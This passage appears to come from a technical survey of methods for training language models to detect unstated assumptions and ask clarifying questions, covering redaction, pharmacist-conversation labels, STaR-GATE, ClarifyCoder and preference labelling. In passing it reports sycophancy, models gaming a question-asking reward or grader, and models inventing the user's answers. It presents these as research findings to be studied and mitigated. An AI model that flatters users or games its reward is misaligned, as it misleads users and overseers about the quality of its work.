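A list of assumptions can also misdescribe the output. In one of Wu's error cases, the extractor listed "tokens expire after 1h" for code whose tokens never expire. Wu suggests that models over-specify security when told to audit code, and that a prompt could require them to find evidence in the code before listing a security assumption.

With code, there is usually a way to check a recorded assumption. Suppose the extractor records that the two-numbers function returns only the first pair. Running the function on [1, 9, 4, 6] with a target of 10 will show whether that is true. This tests the second condition of Wu's definition, that the code behaves as if the assumption were true.

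Some assumptions are easier to check by reading the code. AssumptionMiner tries to link each assumption to the lines that implement it, which also helps developers revise the assumption. On the 109 human-checked assumptions, its default method found the right lines 57% of the time, and a version using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did so 64% of the time. Because both often miss the right lines, a failed link is weak evidence that the extractor made the assumption up.

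Neither check shows why the model made a choice. The extractor has to fill in a reason, but its input is only the request and the finished code, so the reason is a guess.

Assumptions about the user are harder to test, because there may be no program to run. When someone asks "Did I do something wrong?", a model may reassure them because it assumes they want reassurance. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, studied whether such assumptions cause social sycophancy, the excessive affirmation of what users think and do. Before replying, each model either described the three most likely "mental models" of the user or scored the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as seeking validation and seeking information. On questions about personal conflicts and advice, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the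 models' descriptions.

These statements could have been plausible stories with no connection to how the models produced their replies. Cheng and colleagues looked for a connection in three ways, mostly using two Llama models.

They first trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict an assumption score from a model's hidden states. If $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average hidden state over the user's prompt at some layer, the probe predicts

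$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{v}^\top \bar{\mathbf{h}} + b,$$

where training sets the direction $\mathbf{v}$ and the constant $b$. On average, the probes explained 64% of the variation in the scores for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 50% for the 8-billion-parameter one. This shows that the hidden states contain information related to the stated assumption, but the model might not use it.

The researchers then added a sentence to 300 prompts, telling the model to assume either that the user was seeking emotional support or that the user was not. They did the same for the other dimensions. All but two of the 63 probes gave significantly higher scores when the sentence encouraged the assumption.

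The third test, steering, changed the hidden states while the model wrote its reply:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. Strengthening assumptions such as "the user is seeking emotional support" generally made replies more validating, while strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made them less validating. Within the range tested, steering on assumptions lowered the scores that a model gave for reply quality by at most about 10%. Steering directly against sycophancy lowered them by more than half in the worst case.

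This is better evidence than the stated assumptions alone, but the results were uneven. Steering toward "the user wants objectivity" made replies more indirect, the opposite of what the researchers expected. It had little effect on whether models accepted a user's flawed premises, and weak or inconsistent effects on factual questions and Cancer-Myth. Cheng and colleagues caution that the directions may pick up related features of the language, or that an unidentified factor may cause both the stated assumption and the reply.

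A model's own account of its assumptions wasn't always the best guide to its hidden states. For the smaller Llama model, probes worked best when they predicted scores written by the larger one. The smaller model was poor at describing assumptions, which may explain this result better than a general weakness in self-reports.

For code, running the program is the better test when possible, because it determines whether a particular output depends on the assumption. Steering requires access to the model's hidden states, and here it showed only average tendencies along nine dimensions chosen in advance. But it can test assumptions that aren't clearly visible in the output, such as what the user hopes to hear.

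A simpler test for prose needs no access to the model's internals. A developer can add the opposite of the listed assumption to the request and generate the reply again, several times because replies vary. If the listed assumption is that the user wants a short overview, but the replies stay the same when the request asks for full detail, the assumption made little difference.

Asking a model for its assumptions can also change what it does next. Cheng and colleagues found that having a model score the user before replying could make its reply more sycophantic. The model may then act on an assumption partly because it has just stated it. Developers who train models to state their assumptions first should therefore compare the replies with those the models give without stating any.

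## Obtaining labels from experts, removed details and past conversations

To learn to find hidden assumptions, a model needs examples in which somebody has already identified them. The label for a request is a list of what it leaves out, ideally with a rating of how much each omission matters. Developers can get these lists from experts, from complete requests with some details removed, or from records of past conversations.

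### Why good labels are scarce

There is no fixed set of answers for what a request leaves out. *SemEval-2022 Task 7* (Roth, Anthonio and Sauer, 2022) looked at how-to guides that people had later edited for clarity. In one guide to choosing a hair salon, an edit changed "Call and ask questions" to "Call the salon and ask questions", but "the owner" and "the number" would also have made sense. For each edit in the full dataset, crowdworkers rated the inserted phrase and four machine-written alternatives. On average, about 1.8 of the five options were plausible, and a longer list might have contained more.

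People also leave out what seems obvious to them. The writer of the salon guide, for example, presumably knew whom to call. An earlier pilot study by two of the same researchers found about 6,000 edits of this kind in the revision histories of more than 250,000 guides. Experts may do the same when they ask questions. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses records of pharmacists, who usually finished questioning a patient within three to five turns. It suggests that an expert may skip a safety question, such as one about allergies, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

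Annotators disagree, too. Roth and colleagues had two crowdworkers score each option in the training set from 1 to 5, and labelled an average between 2.5 and 4 "neutral". That label covers 36% of the options. Both workers found some of these options middling, so real disagreement is less common than that. But the workers only judged whether a phrase made sense, and people might disagree more about whether a gap justifies interrupting somebody with a question. Even this simpler task took about 60,000 ratings for roughly 5,000 sentences.

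Finally, it is hard to tell how important a detail is until someone tries the task without it. *AM-Bench* (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on tasks with information withheld. In one task that lacked a constraint, the agents finished in 49 of 60 runs but broke the rules, and no run succeeded. In another that lacked its goal, the agents followed the rules in all 60 runs but never finished. *LHAW* (2026) studied where agents had gone wrong on 33 tasks and sorted the missing information into four kinds (goals, constraints, inputs and context).

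### Having experts write or check the labels

*DOLOMITES* (2024) collected 519 descriptions of writing tasks from 266 experts in 25 fields, including medicine, law and civil engineering. Each description contains an objective, a procedure, an input section and an output specification. The descriptions were then turned into concrete examples.

These descriptions contain professional knowledge that an outsider couldn't easily supply, but each expert contributed only about two on average, so a large collection needs many experts. The experts also described whole tasks without marking what a client would forget to mention, so someone else has to decide which parts to treat as hidden. If a step seemed too obvious for the expert to write down, it can't be used as a hidden detail because it isn't in the description.

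Checking a list of assumptions takes less work than writing one. For Wu, two developers, each with at least five years of professional experience, checked 111 candidate assumptions from GPT-4o and the lines of code it had linked to each one. Each worked alone for about four hours, then they met for an hour to settle their disagreements. This took about ten person-hours, or five and a half minutes per assumption. They removed two assumptions and corrected the category of eight. At the same rate, checking the benchmark's other 567 assumptions would take about 51 person-hours.

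Wu reports agreement as Cohen's κ:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. The developers agreed on categories 88.3% of the time before their meeting, with a κ of 0.85. They disagreed only once on whether a candidate was valid, but κ was only 0.66 because they accepted nearly every candidate. Chance alone would have given about 97% agreement, so that one disagreement removed a third of the possible agreement above chance.

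Neither figure shows whether the list was complete. If GPT-4o overlooked an assumption, neither developer could classify it, so the omission would not affect κ.

A developer could estimate how many assumptions are missing by having two people write lists independently. Suppose one person finds 8 assumptions in a program and the other finds 6, with 4 on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's assumptions, so the 6 are perhaps half of a total of about 12. Together they have found 10, so about two are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both people overlook the same things, which is likely when they share a profession and find the same things obvious.

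### Removing details from complete requests

Redaction means removing details from a complete request, as Wen and colleagues did for their tests. Because the developer creates the gaps, nobody has to find them. The developer still needs complete requests to start with, but a language model can remove the details.

Huang and colleagues used the simplest version, showing the model the objective and input of each DOLOMITES task and hiding the procedure and output specification. They say that users rarely state these parts outright, but they didn't test this. Hiding the same parts every time requires no judgement about individual tasks, but a model could learn to ask about steps and format without reading the request closely. The hidden procedure is also expert knowledge, so a lawyer delegating a familiar document could explain how to write it, but a client who needs the same document probably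 couldn't.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, a paper on image generation, started with very detailed image descriptions and removed a varying number of details. A language model gave each detail an importance weight between 0 and 1, in addition to the yes/no check mentioned earlier (such as "Is the car red?"). A program then chose how many details to remove, from one up to a fixed maximum, so the assistant couldn't rely on always asking the same number of questions. It drew the details to remove one at a time, with more important details more likely to be chosen. Another language model turned the remaining details into a short, natural request.

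The weights are a model's rough estimates of importance, but they made little difference to the scores. Weighted and unweighted scores correlated at 0.985 or above and ranked every evaluation identically. This may be partly because important details were more likely to be drawn for hiding, so the hidden ones would have fairly similar weights.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) starts from existing questions with known answers in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. The researchers used a single prompt to have a language model remove or blur important details and list what it took out. In their example, the original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, and asks for the most likely diagnosis given his ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). The shortened version is "A patient presents with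 chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" The list of missing details includes his age, medical history, the sudden onset and the pattern on the ECG.

The same method can produce false presuppositions. For a second set of questions, the model keeps all the original facts, adds confident but wrong claims, and lists the claims an assistant has to correct. The benchmark, AskBench, has 400 questions of each kind.

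A program discards any output in the wrong format, and Zhao and colleagues audited a sample of the questions for quality. But some of the details the model removed may not affect the answer. If the ECG clearly shows a heart attack, the diagnosis may be the same whether the man is 45 or 65, in which case his age isn't a hidden assumption in the sense used here. Since the right answer is known, a developer can test for this by putting back every detail except one and having a strong model answer the question several times. If the answers stay correct, the developer can probably take that detail off the list.

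### One redaction from start to finish

The authentication request from earlier can show how the weighted method works. Suppose the complete specification is:

"Implement a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token. Hash passwords with bcrypt. Keep sessions in a database. Tokens should expire after one hour and be 32 characters long. Lock an account after three failed logins."

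The first sentence is the task itself and stays in. The other details might look like this, with weights invented for the example:

| Detail | Weight | Check | Result of the draw |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Passwords hashed with bcrypt | 0.9 | Does the code use bcrypt? | Kept |
| Sessions in a database | 0.9 | Do sessions survive a restart? | Removed |
| Tokens expire after an hour | 0.6 | Does the code reject a token after an hour? | Removed |
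| Account locks after three failures | 0.4 | Does a fourth attempt fail even with the right password? | Kept |
| Tokens have 32 characters | 0.2 | Is each token 32 characters long? | Kept |

The weights add up to 3.0, so the database has a 0.9/3.0, or 30%, chance of being picked first. If it is, the remaining weights add up to 2.1, and expiry has a 0.6/2.1, or about 29%, chance of being picked next. This pair is picked about 16% of the time, counting both orders, while the two least important details are picked together only 2% of the time. With equal weights, each pair would have a 10% chance.

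A language model then writes the incomplete request from the remaining details, for example: "I need a login system that checks credentials and returns a 32-character session token. Use bcrypt, and lock accounts after three failed logins." The hidden list contains the database and the one-hour expiry, with their weights and checks.

Before training on this pair, the developer should first check whether the request gives away a hidden detail. If the specification had also included a nightly job to delete expired sessions from the database, keeping that sentence in the request would have revealed both hidden details.

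It also matters whether a model would get the detail right without asking. *LHAW* scored each removable piece of a task for how critical it was and how easy it was to guess. A developer can estimate how easy a detail is to guess by having a model write the code ten times without asking anything. If nearly every version stores sessions in a database, a question about storage would waste the user's time, however important storage is.

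### Getting labels from past conversations

Old conversations can show what an expert thought was missing, because the expert went on to ask about it. Huang and colleagues point out that user logs are often noisy and private, so mostly organisations that already have suitable records can use this source. In Learn-to-Ask, Wei and colleagues at Alibaba used 2,000 conversations between licensed pharmacists and people looking for over-the-counter medicine.

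The method cuts each conversation at every turn. Let $C_{t-1}$ be everything said before turn $t$. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, reads $C_{t-1}$ and the rest of the conversation and lists the relevant facts that the patient does not give until later. This list, $I_t^*$, is the label for what to ask. A second label, $s_t^*$, is "stop" if the list is empty and "continue" otherwise.

In one of their examples, a patient has a cold and a bad cough. The labels change as the conversation goes on:

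| What the patient has said | Still to find out ($I_t^*$) | Decision ($s_t^*$) |
|---|---|---|
| Has a cold and a bad cough | Fever, type of cough, colour of phlegm | Continue |
| Has no fever | Type of cough, colour of phlegm | Continue |
| Is coughing up yellow phlegm | Nothing | Stop |

Another pharmacist might have asked about the cough before the fever. Supervised fine-tuning on this conversation would teach a model to copy the order of the first pharmacist's questions, whereas Learn-to-Ask counts a question about anything still on the list as good.

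The lists come from a language model and may be wrong, so people check a small number of them. A program then tries different wordings of the extraction prompt and keeps the one that produces lists closest to the checked ones. It does the same with the prompt for the model that grades questions.

Some facts come up in almost every conversation, such as pregnancy, which pharmacists routinely ask about. A model could earn easy points by always asking about them, so Wei and colleagues exclude very general facts from the lists. One way they suggest is to flag any fact that appears in more than, say, 80% of a sample. This stops the model from exploiting the score, but it can also remove routine safety questions from the labels. A medical service would need another way to make sure the model asks them.

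During training, a reply that contains a question $a_t$ and a decision $s_t$ gets the score

$$R = R_s\,(1 + \beta R_a) + \Omega.$$

$R_s$ is 1 if the decision to continue or stop matches the label and 0 otherwise. $R_a$ is 1 for a question aimed exactly at something on the list, 0.5 for a relevant but less precise question, and 0 for an irrelevant one. The constant $\beta$ sets how much the question counts. $\Omega$ gives up to one point for the right format. A single question gets full marks and two get half, because a model that asked many questions at once would be more likely to hit something on the list. Multiplying by $R_s$ means that even a good question gets no credit after the pharmacist would have stopped. For each point in a conversation, the model writes five replies, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

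Wei and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,600 of the conversations and tested them on the other 400. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Training | Questions exactly on target | Continued when it should | Stopped when it should |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7B | None | 13 | 98 | 16 |
| 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 8 | 94 | 74 |
| 7B | Preference optimisation | 5 | 94 | 36 |
| 7B | Learn-to-Ask | 41 | 94 | 93 |
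| 32B | None | 13 | 92 | 52 |
| 32B | Supervised fine-tuning | 11 | 94 | 87 |
| 32B | Preference optimisation | 4 | 52 | 87 |
| 32B | Learn-to-Ask | 37 | 93 | 88 |

Learn-to-Ask roughly tripled the share of questions exactly on target and taught the smaller model to stop asking questions, which it had rarely done before. Supervised fine-tuning made both models considerably better at stopping but made their questions slightly worse. A newer reinforcement learning algorithm, CISPO, raised the share of questions on target further, to 47% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger one.

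Both parts of the score mattered. Without the reward for good questions, the share on target was 19% for both models. Without the reward for decisions or any training examples of stopping, the smaller model stopped correctly only 2% of the time. Adding the two parts instead of multiplying them made little difference, with total scores slightly lower for the smaller model and slightly higher for the larger.

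The comparison with preference optimisation isn't very informative, because the rejected reply in each pair was an irrelevant remark and a model could learn to tell the two apart without learning which questions are good. Qwen2.5-32B also both wrote the lists and graded the questions, in training and in the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that grader scores highly. The labels cover only what the pharmacist found out, so a useful question that the pharmacist never thought of counts as a miss.

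Alibaba then trained a 32B model on more than a hundred times as much data and put it into a medication service with thousands of daily users. In a four-week live test, the model collected complete information in 93% of cases, and 88% of its questions counted as good. Its conversations ended in a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in a parallel service run by people.

The purchase figure is weak evidence of whether the model asked better questions than a pharmacist would. It compares the model with historical data, so the customers or the products may have differed, and a customer can buy a medicine without getting the right advice. The live test included a control group that used the previous model, but Wei and colleagues don't report its results.

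### Do people leave out what a machine would remove?

In the worked example of redaction, the final request specifies the length of the tokens but not where to store the sessions. A real developer would more likely specify the storage and leave out the token length. The main objection to redaction is that if a machine removes details people would normally mention, a model trained on the results may learn to look for the wrong gaps.

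In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 real questions from Korean online communities, each posted with an image. GPT-5.1 rewrote every question to state the missing information, and three people checked the rewrites. One user asked, "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?" The rewrite names the game, Genshin Impact, and the quest in which the dragons appear. Another user asked how to remove "this", meaning a metal fitting left in the ceiling after a hook came off.

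These people left out the setting or the name of the thing they were asking about. Huang and colleagues' rule always keeps the objective and the input, so it would never produce such a gap. A model trained on their data practices asking how to do a task but gets little practice asking what the task is about.

Rewriting the Korean questions to include the omitted details raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6%, and that of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. But the questions are harder than usual, because Choi and colleagues had dropped those that older models could already answer well. The rewrites also drew on the images, so a model could in principle have worked out some of the missing information from them, and a rewrite that names an object may give away part of the answer. With a redacted request, the model usually can't get the missing information without asking.

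The edited how-to guides also suggest that people often leave out what a reader can infer. In the pilot study, a language model's first suggestion for the missing phrase matched the human edit in more than 56% of cases, and one of its first ten suggestions matched in 78%. These phrases had all appeared earlier in the text, which made them easier to guess. But weighted redaction is more likely to remove important details, whether or not anyone could infer them, so a model trained only on such requests might ask about things it could have worked out.

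Other evidence is more favourable to redaction. Wen and colleagues modelled their incomplete research questions on omissions in real ones, and GPT-4o could barely distinguish the incomplete questions from people's first drafts. But GPT-4o judged the questions in isolation, so the test doesn't show whether a set of redacted requests has a realistic mix of gaps.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* provides the most direct evidence that training on text with details removed by machine can carry over to details that people leave out, at least for images. After training on redacted image descriptions, the assistant worked with 76 people who wrote their own requests and chose what to omit. It helped them match a reference image more closely than the untrained model did, and it asked fewer questions.

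But those people had a picture to match, so they could answer most questions by looking at it. Someone who wants an illustration for a leaflet may not have thought about the lighting. Redaction can't produce examples of this, because the specification has a definite answer for every removed detail. A developer would have to add examples in which the user has no preference and the model should choose.

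The mix of missing details is easier to fix. A developer can read a few hundred real requests, count each kind of missing detail, and remove details in the same proportions. For example, the reworded research questions that Wen and colleagues studied lacked a limit on scope more often than they lacked a preference, so redacted research questions should too.

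## Supervised training on annotated examples

Supervised fine-tuning needs a written reply for each request. A list of the details missing from the request shows what the reply has to address, but a person or a program still has to decide whether the model should ask, state an assumption or go ahead, and then write the reply.

### What one example contains

The redacted login request from the last section leaves out two details: sessions belong in a database, and tokens expire after an hour. One full training example could look like this:

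| Part | Content | Does the model learn to write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "I need a login system that checks credentials and returns a 32-character session token. Use bcrypt, and lock accounts after three failed logins." | No |
| Decomposition | Settled: hashing, token length, lockout. Open: session storage, token expiry | Yes |
| Assumptions | Storage: memory by default, or a database. Expiry: 24 hours by default, or something shorter | Yes |
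| Chosen action | Ask about storage, state the expiry time | Yes |
| Question | "Do sessions have to survive a restart?" | Yes |
| User's reply | "Yes, keep them in our database." | No |
| Final result | Code that uses the database, with a note that tokens expire after 24 hours and how to change this | Yes |

Whoever builds the example knows that the user wants an expiry time of one hour, but the user never mentions it in this conversation. If the code used one hour, training would reward the model for producing a detail it had no way of knowing.

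The dataset also needs complete requests that the model answers straight away, so that it doesn't learn to ask every time.

### What the training loss rewards

If $x$ is the request and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens that follow it, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for the rest. A token with $m_t = 1$ adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The loss therefore penalizes the model for favoring a question worded differently from the example, even if that question would have helped the user just as much.

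Researchers differ on whether to include the user's replies in the training loss. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, leave them out. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) computes the loss on the whole sequence, including the simulated user's replies, so that the model learns to move smoothly between reasoning, asking and using the answer. This also trains the model to write the user's part. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe models that asked the user a question and then answered it themselves. The paper doesn't attribute this to training on the user's replies, but leaving them out seems safer.

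### Who writes the examples

Experts can write realistic examples, but not many of them. In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) considered an existing set of 164 human-curated problems too small for fine-tuning and a larger set too expensive to write by hand, so they used a language model to produce 29,896 examples.

Synthetic examples are cheap, but the model that writes them is usually given the complete request, so its questions may depend on details that the model being trained isn't given. For self-generated examples, the model being trained takes part in many conversations and a program keeps the best ones. The model can therefore already produce the questions it is trained on, but this method can't teach it a question that never comes up in those conversations.

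### STaR-GATE: training on the questions that worked

STaR-GATE is an early and influential version of the self-generated approach. Andukuri and colleagues took 550 everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak, and had GPT-4 invent 110 personas. GPT-4 then wrote an ideal answer for each of 25,500 pairs of request and persona, with the persona in view. The model to be trained, Mistral-7B-Instruct, saw only the request. Training repeats these steps:

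1. For each pair, the model holds ten conversations of up to three questions each with a simulated user, a larger model that knows the persona.
2. A program scores each conversation $s$ by $\log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$, the log-probability that the original, untrained model gives to the ideal answer $g$ after the request $t$ and the conversation.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring of the ten.
4. The current model writes its own answer at the end of that conversation.
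5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the questions and answers it should produce, then start again with the new model and a different set of requests and personas.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 72% of the time, on requests and personas that neither model had seen in training. With weaker models as the simulated user, the highest rates were 65% and 62%.

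Step 4 was essential. When Andukuri and colleagues trained on the questions alone, the model lost its ability to answer and its win rate fell with each round. When they used GPT-4's ideal answers instead of the model's own, the win rate dropped at first and then settled at 50%. They attribute this to hallucination, because the ideal answers contained facts about the persona that had never come up in the conversation, which is also the problem with the one-hour expiry time.

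Better questions explain only part of the 72%. When the original model wrote answers from the trained model's conversations, it won 57% of comparisons after two rounds and 50% after three. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the model learning to use what the user said.

STaR-GATE also doesn't teach a model when to ask. The researchers fixed each conversation's length in advance, spreading the lengths evenly, and every conversation they kept contained at least one question. The ideal answers may also reward more personal detail than people want. For example, GPT-4's interview advice for one persona, an astrophysicist, compared unexpected questions to the mysterious letters she had been receiving.

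In a small follow-up, the method worked almost as well without GPT-4. Llama 3 8B was used for every role, including writing the ideal answers, and reached 65% after one round, compared with 66% when GPT-4 wrote them.

A recent successor adds the decision to answer. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed details from real requests to a commercial assistant. At each point in a conversation, a strong model that could see the missing details proposed several questions, and a simulated user answered them. The researchers scored each path by how many details the final answer covered, minus a charge for length, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the best paths. The table shows how often it asked a question, in percent:

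| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Goal unclear | Goal and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Prompted to ask | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the best paths | 82.0 | 85.6 | 6.4 |

The prompt made the model ask questions about almost all requests equally often, while fine-tuning taught it to distinguish incomplete requests from complete ones. Reinforcement learning on the same conversations added about six more points on the incomplete requests.

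### ClarifyCoder: more questions, worse programs

Wu and colleagues started from APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems. Google's Gemini rewrote each problem to make it ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, then wrote clarifying questions for the new version. It saw the original problem while doing so but had instructions not to mention it. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the rewritten problems and questions, and tested it on altered HumanEval problems. One version counted the problem text in the loss as well as the question, and the other counted only the question. All figures are percentages:

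| Model | Asked | Asked a good question | Passed all tests after clarification | Passed on the complete problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek Coder | 24.1 | 21.3 | 42.0 | 73.6 |
| ClarifyCoder, loss on both | 57.4 | 47.7 | 35.3 | 73.0 |
| ClarifyCoder, loss on question only | 63.6 | 51.9 | 29.4 | 74.9 |

The asking rate more than doubled, but the questions did not improve. The "good question" column appears to give good questions as a percentage of all responses. If so, about 88% of the original model's questions were good, compared with 82–83% of ClarifyCoder's.

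Wu and colleagues' claim that ClarifyCoder maintains its ability to write code holds for complete problems. After a clarifying conversation, however, its code passed tests less often than code from the original model, even though ClarifyCoder had asked more questions and received answers.

The pass rate fell most on contradictory problems. The original model asked about only 2% of them and passed 67%. The version trained with loss only on the question asked about 49% and passed 36%. Many of its questions were probably unnecessary, but that alone shouldn't halve the pass rate. A likelier cause is that every clarifying example ended with the question, so the training never showed the model how to write code from the user's answer. STaR-GATE's questions-only version failed similarly.

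*ClarEval* (2026) has since provided a larger test for code, with 2,250 requests made by adding three kinds of ambiguity to 750 programming problems.

### Where supervised training failed

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B on the synthetic conversations described earlier. Each fine-tuned model could ask up to five questions, and GPT-4o without fine-tuning then wrote the text, so differences in the score came from the questions. After fine-tuning, the score for covering the hidden requirements fell from 0.51 to 0.47 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

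These drops are small, and the researchers report a significance test only for their reinforcement-learning model. The results also varied by field. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's score in social science from 0.56 to 0.62 but lowered it in technology from 0.50 to 0.36. Qwen's score fell in social science and rose in the humanities. The safest reading is that fine-tuning didn't help. For a primary-school maths plan, for example, GPT-4o asked about learning outcomes both before and after fine-tuning.

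Li and colleagues' system, CIGAsk, begins with supervised fine-tuning on conversations that include clarification. They tested it on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports, of which 16% are ambiguous. One question, about a company's operating loss carryforward, is ambiguous because the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. Fine-tuning raised the answer score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.312 to 0.581, and the 3-billion-parameter version reached 0.543, but neither model asked any clarifying questions.

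A model could get the better score without any skill at handling ambiguity. Most of the questions are clear, and the score measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model can gain a lot by learning to give only the figure.

### Can a model learn timing by imitation?

One explanation is that examples teach a model what a question looks like but not when to ask one. *Reasoning While Asking* makes this argument about its own supervised stage, which doesn't directly train the model to judge whether a question is necessary.

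*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) is a strong counterexample. In its shopping game, a user refers to an item such as "that jacket", and the model either asks about one attribute or names an item from a list of candidates. Khebour and Krishnaswamy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the decisions of a program that was given the right item and always asked the question that best divided the remaining candidates. The fine-tuned model asked a question in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones.

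The clear cases listed only one candidate, so the model could decide from the length of the list. Knowing when to stop asking questions was harder, but by imitation the model still learned to ask the right number in 89% of the cases that needed two and 67% of those that needed three or more.

Imitation can't teach a model how much each mistake lowers its score. In this game, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question deducts 0.1. Guessing between two items earns 0 on average, whereas asking first earns 0.9, so failing to ask loses nine times as many points as asking an unnecessary question. The supervised loss treats both mistakes only as departures from the example. If the deduction for questions increased, the model would keep asking until somebody produced new examples.

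### Too many clear requests

Clear requests may also outnumber ambiguous ones so heavily that the model learns to answer everything. If a model can't tell the two apart, its loss is lowest when its probability of asking a clarifying question equals the share of training examples that contain one. If that share is 16%, a model that always gives its most probable reply will never ask.

An imbalance between training examples that need a question and those that don't does much less harm if the model can tell the two apart. In the shopping game, two-thirds of the real examples needed no question. Khebour and Krishnaswamy added 18,600 synthetic examples, which cut that share to about a quarter, but the average reward rose only from 0.908 to 0.938. ClarifyCoder asked questions in 43% of cases when only a fifth of its training examples contained them, and in 57% when all of the examples did.

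PACIFIC's ambiguities are harder to see, because the model has to notice that an ordinary question matches two columns of a table. Zhang and colleagues used much more obvious gaps, such as "Help me work on this article". Even after reinforcement learning, their Qwen model asked about only 16% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a dataset it had not been trained on.

This may be why CIGAsk's supervised model never asked, but the evidence is incomplete. The 16% figure is for PACIFIC as a whole, and Li and colleagues don't say how many of the fine-tuning conversations began with a clear request. A developer with the same problem could compare the model's probability of asking on ambiguous and clear requests. If it is clearly higher on ambiguous requests but still below one half, the model has learned the difference, and more ambiguous examples should help. If the two probabilities are equal,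 changing the mix will only make the model ask more often on both kinds of request.

### Conversations written with the answer in view

Timing matters less for Huang and colleagues' models, because the test prompted them to ask. The model that generated their training conversations already knew the hidden requirements, so it could steer toward them in ways the trained model couldn't copy. The fine-tuned models still tended to ask about information already in the request. Qwen did this before fine-tuning too, so fine-tuning didn't cause the problem, though it failed to remove it.

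Knowing the missing details can't be the whole explanation, since the question writers in Zhang and colleagues' work and in ClarifyCoder knew them too. Zhang and colleagues tried each question on a simulated user and trained only on the conversations that led to good answers, while Huang and colleagues describe no such filtering. I suspect the filtering matters more than who wrote the questions, but nobody has compared filtered and unfiltered versions of the same conversations.

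### A start for reinforcement learning

A supervised model that never asks for clarification can still be a useful starting point for reinforcement learning. CIGAsk's supervised stage used about 1,300 conversations and took 84 training steps, or about an hour and a half on eight H100 processors. Reinforcement learning then took about 22 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model, which afterward asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones.

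Reinforcement learning can only reward questions that the model asks. CIGAsk makes five attempts at each request. If the model asks a question in 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of the five includes a question is about 5%. If it asks in 20% of attempts, the chance is about 67%. Training the model on a few hundred good examples first can therefore prevent many wasted attempts, and it also teaches the model the format that the training program requires.

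Li and colleagues didn't run CIGAsk without its supervised stage, so they can't show how much that stage contributed. A supervised stage isn't always necessary. Huang and colleagues describe none before their reinforcement learning, which raised Qwen's score to 0.65. Their prompt already told the model to ask questions, so there were plenty of questions to reward from the beginning.

Reinforcement learning also does not always improve on a good supervised model. In the shopping game, two standard methods started from the fine-tuned model and ended up performing slightly worse. But the training examples in that game came from a program that was close to optimal and knew the right item at every step. Developers rarely have such a program for real requests.

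Supervised training can also make a model worse at other tasks, which is a reason to keep this stage short. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations about questions with missing details. It got better at handling such questions but could do worse on other tasks, most noticeably on HealthBench, a test of replies to health questions.

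## Refining the model with preferences

Unlike supervised training, preference optimisation also shows the model which replies to avoid. The result depends on who judges which of two replies is better, and the usual way of judging may be one reason models guess.

### Judging a question before anyone has answered it

In ordinary preference labelling, an annotator reads a conversation and ranks several candidates for the next reply. For the login request, one candidate might be finished code that keeps sessions in memory, and another might be the question "Do sessions have to survive a restart?" The annotator never sees the code that would follow the user's answer to the question. The annotator also didn't write the request, so they may not notice that the finished code depends on a guess about restarts.

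*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) made an early version of this argument. It describes training on human feedback as roughly maximising the average of $U(\theta, q, a)$, where $\theta$ is the user's goal, $q$ the request and $a$ a single reply. But users care about the value of the whole conversation. Annotators also have to imagine $\theta$, and their tastes can differ from users', for example by favouring longer answers.

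Labelling instructions can make this worse. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preferences, came with instructions to penalise answers that are too short and miss important information. A labeller who followed them literally would mark down any response that was only a one-line question.

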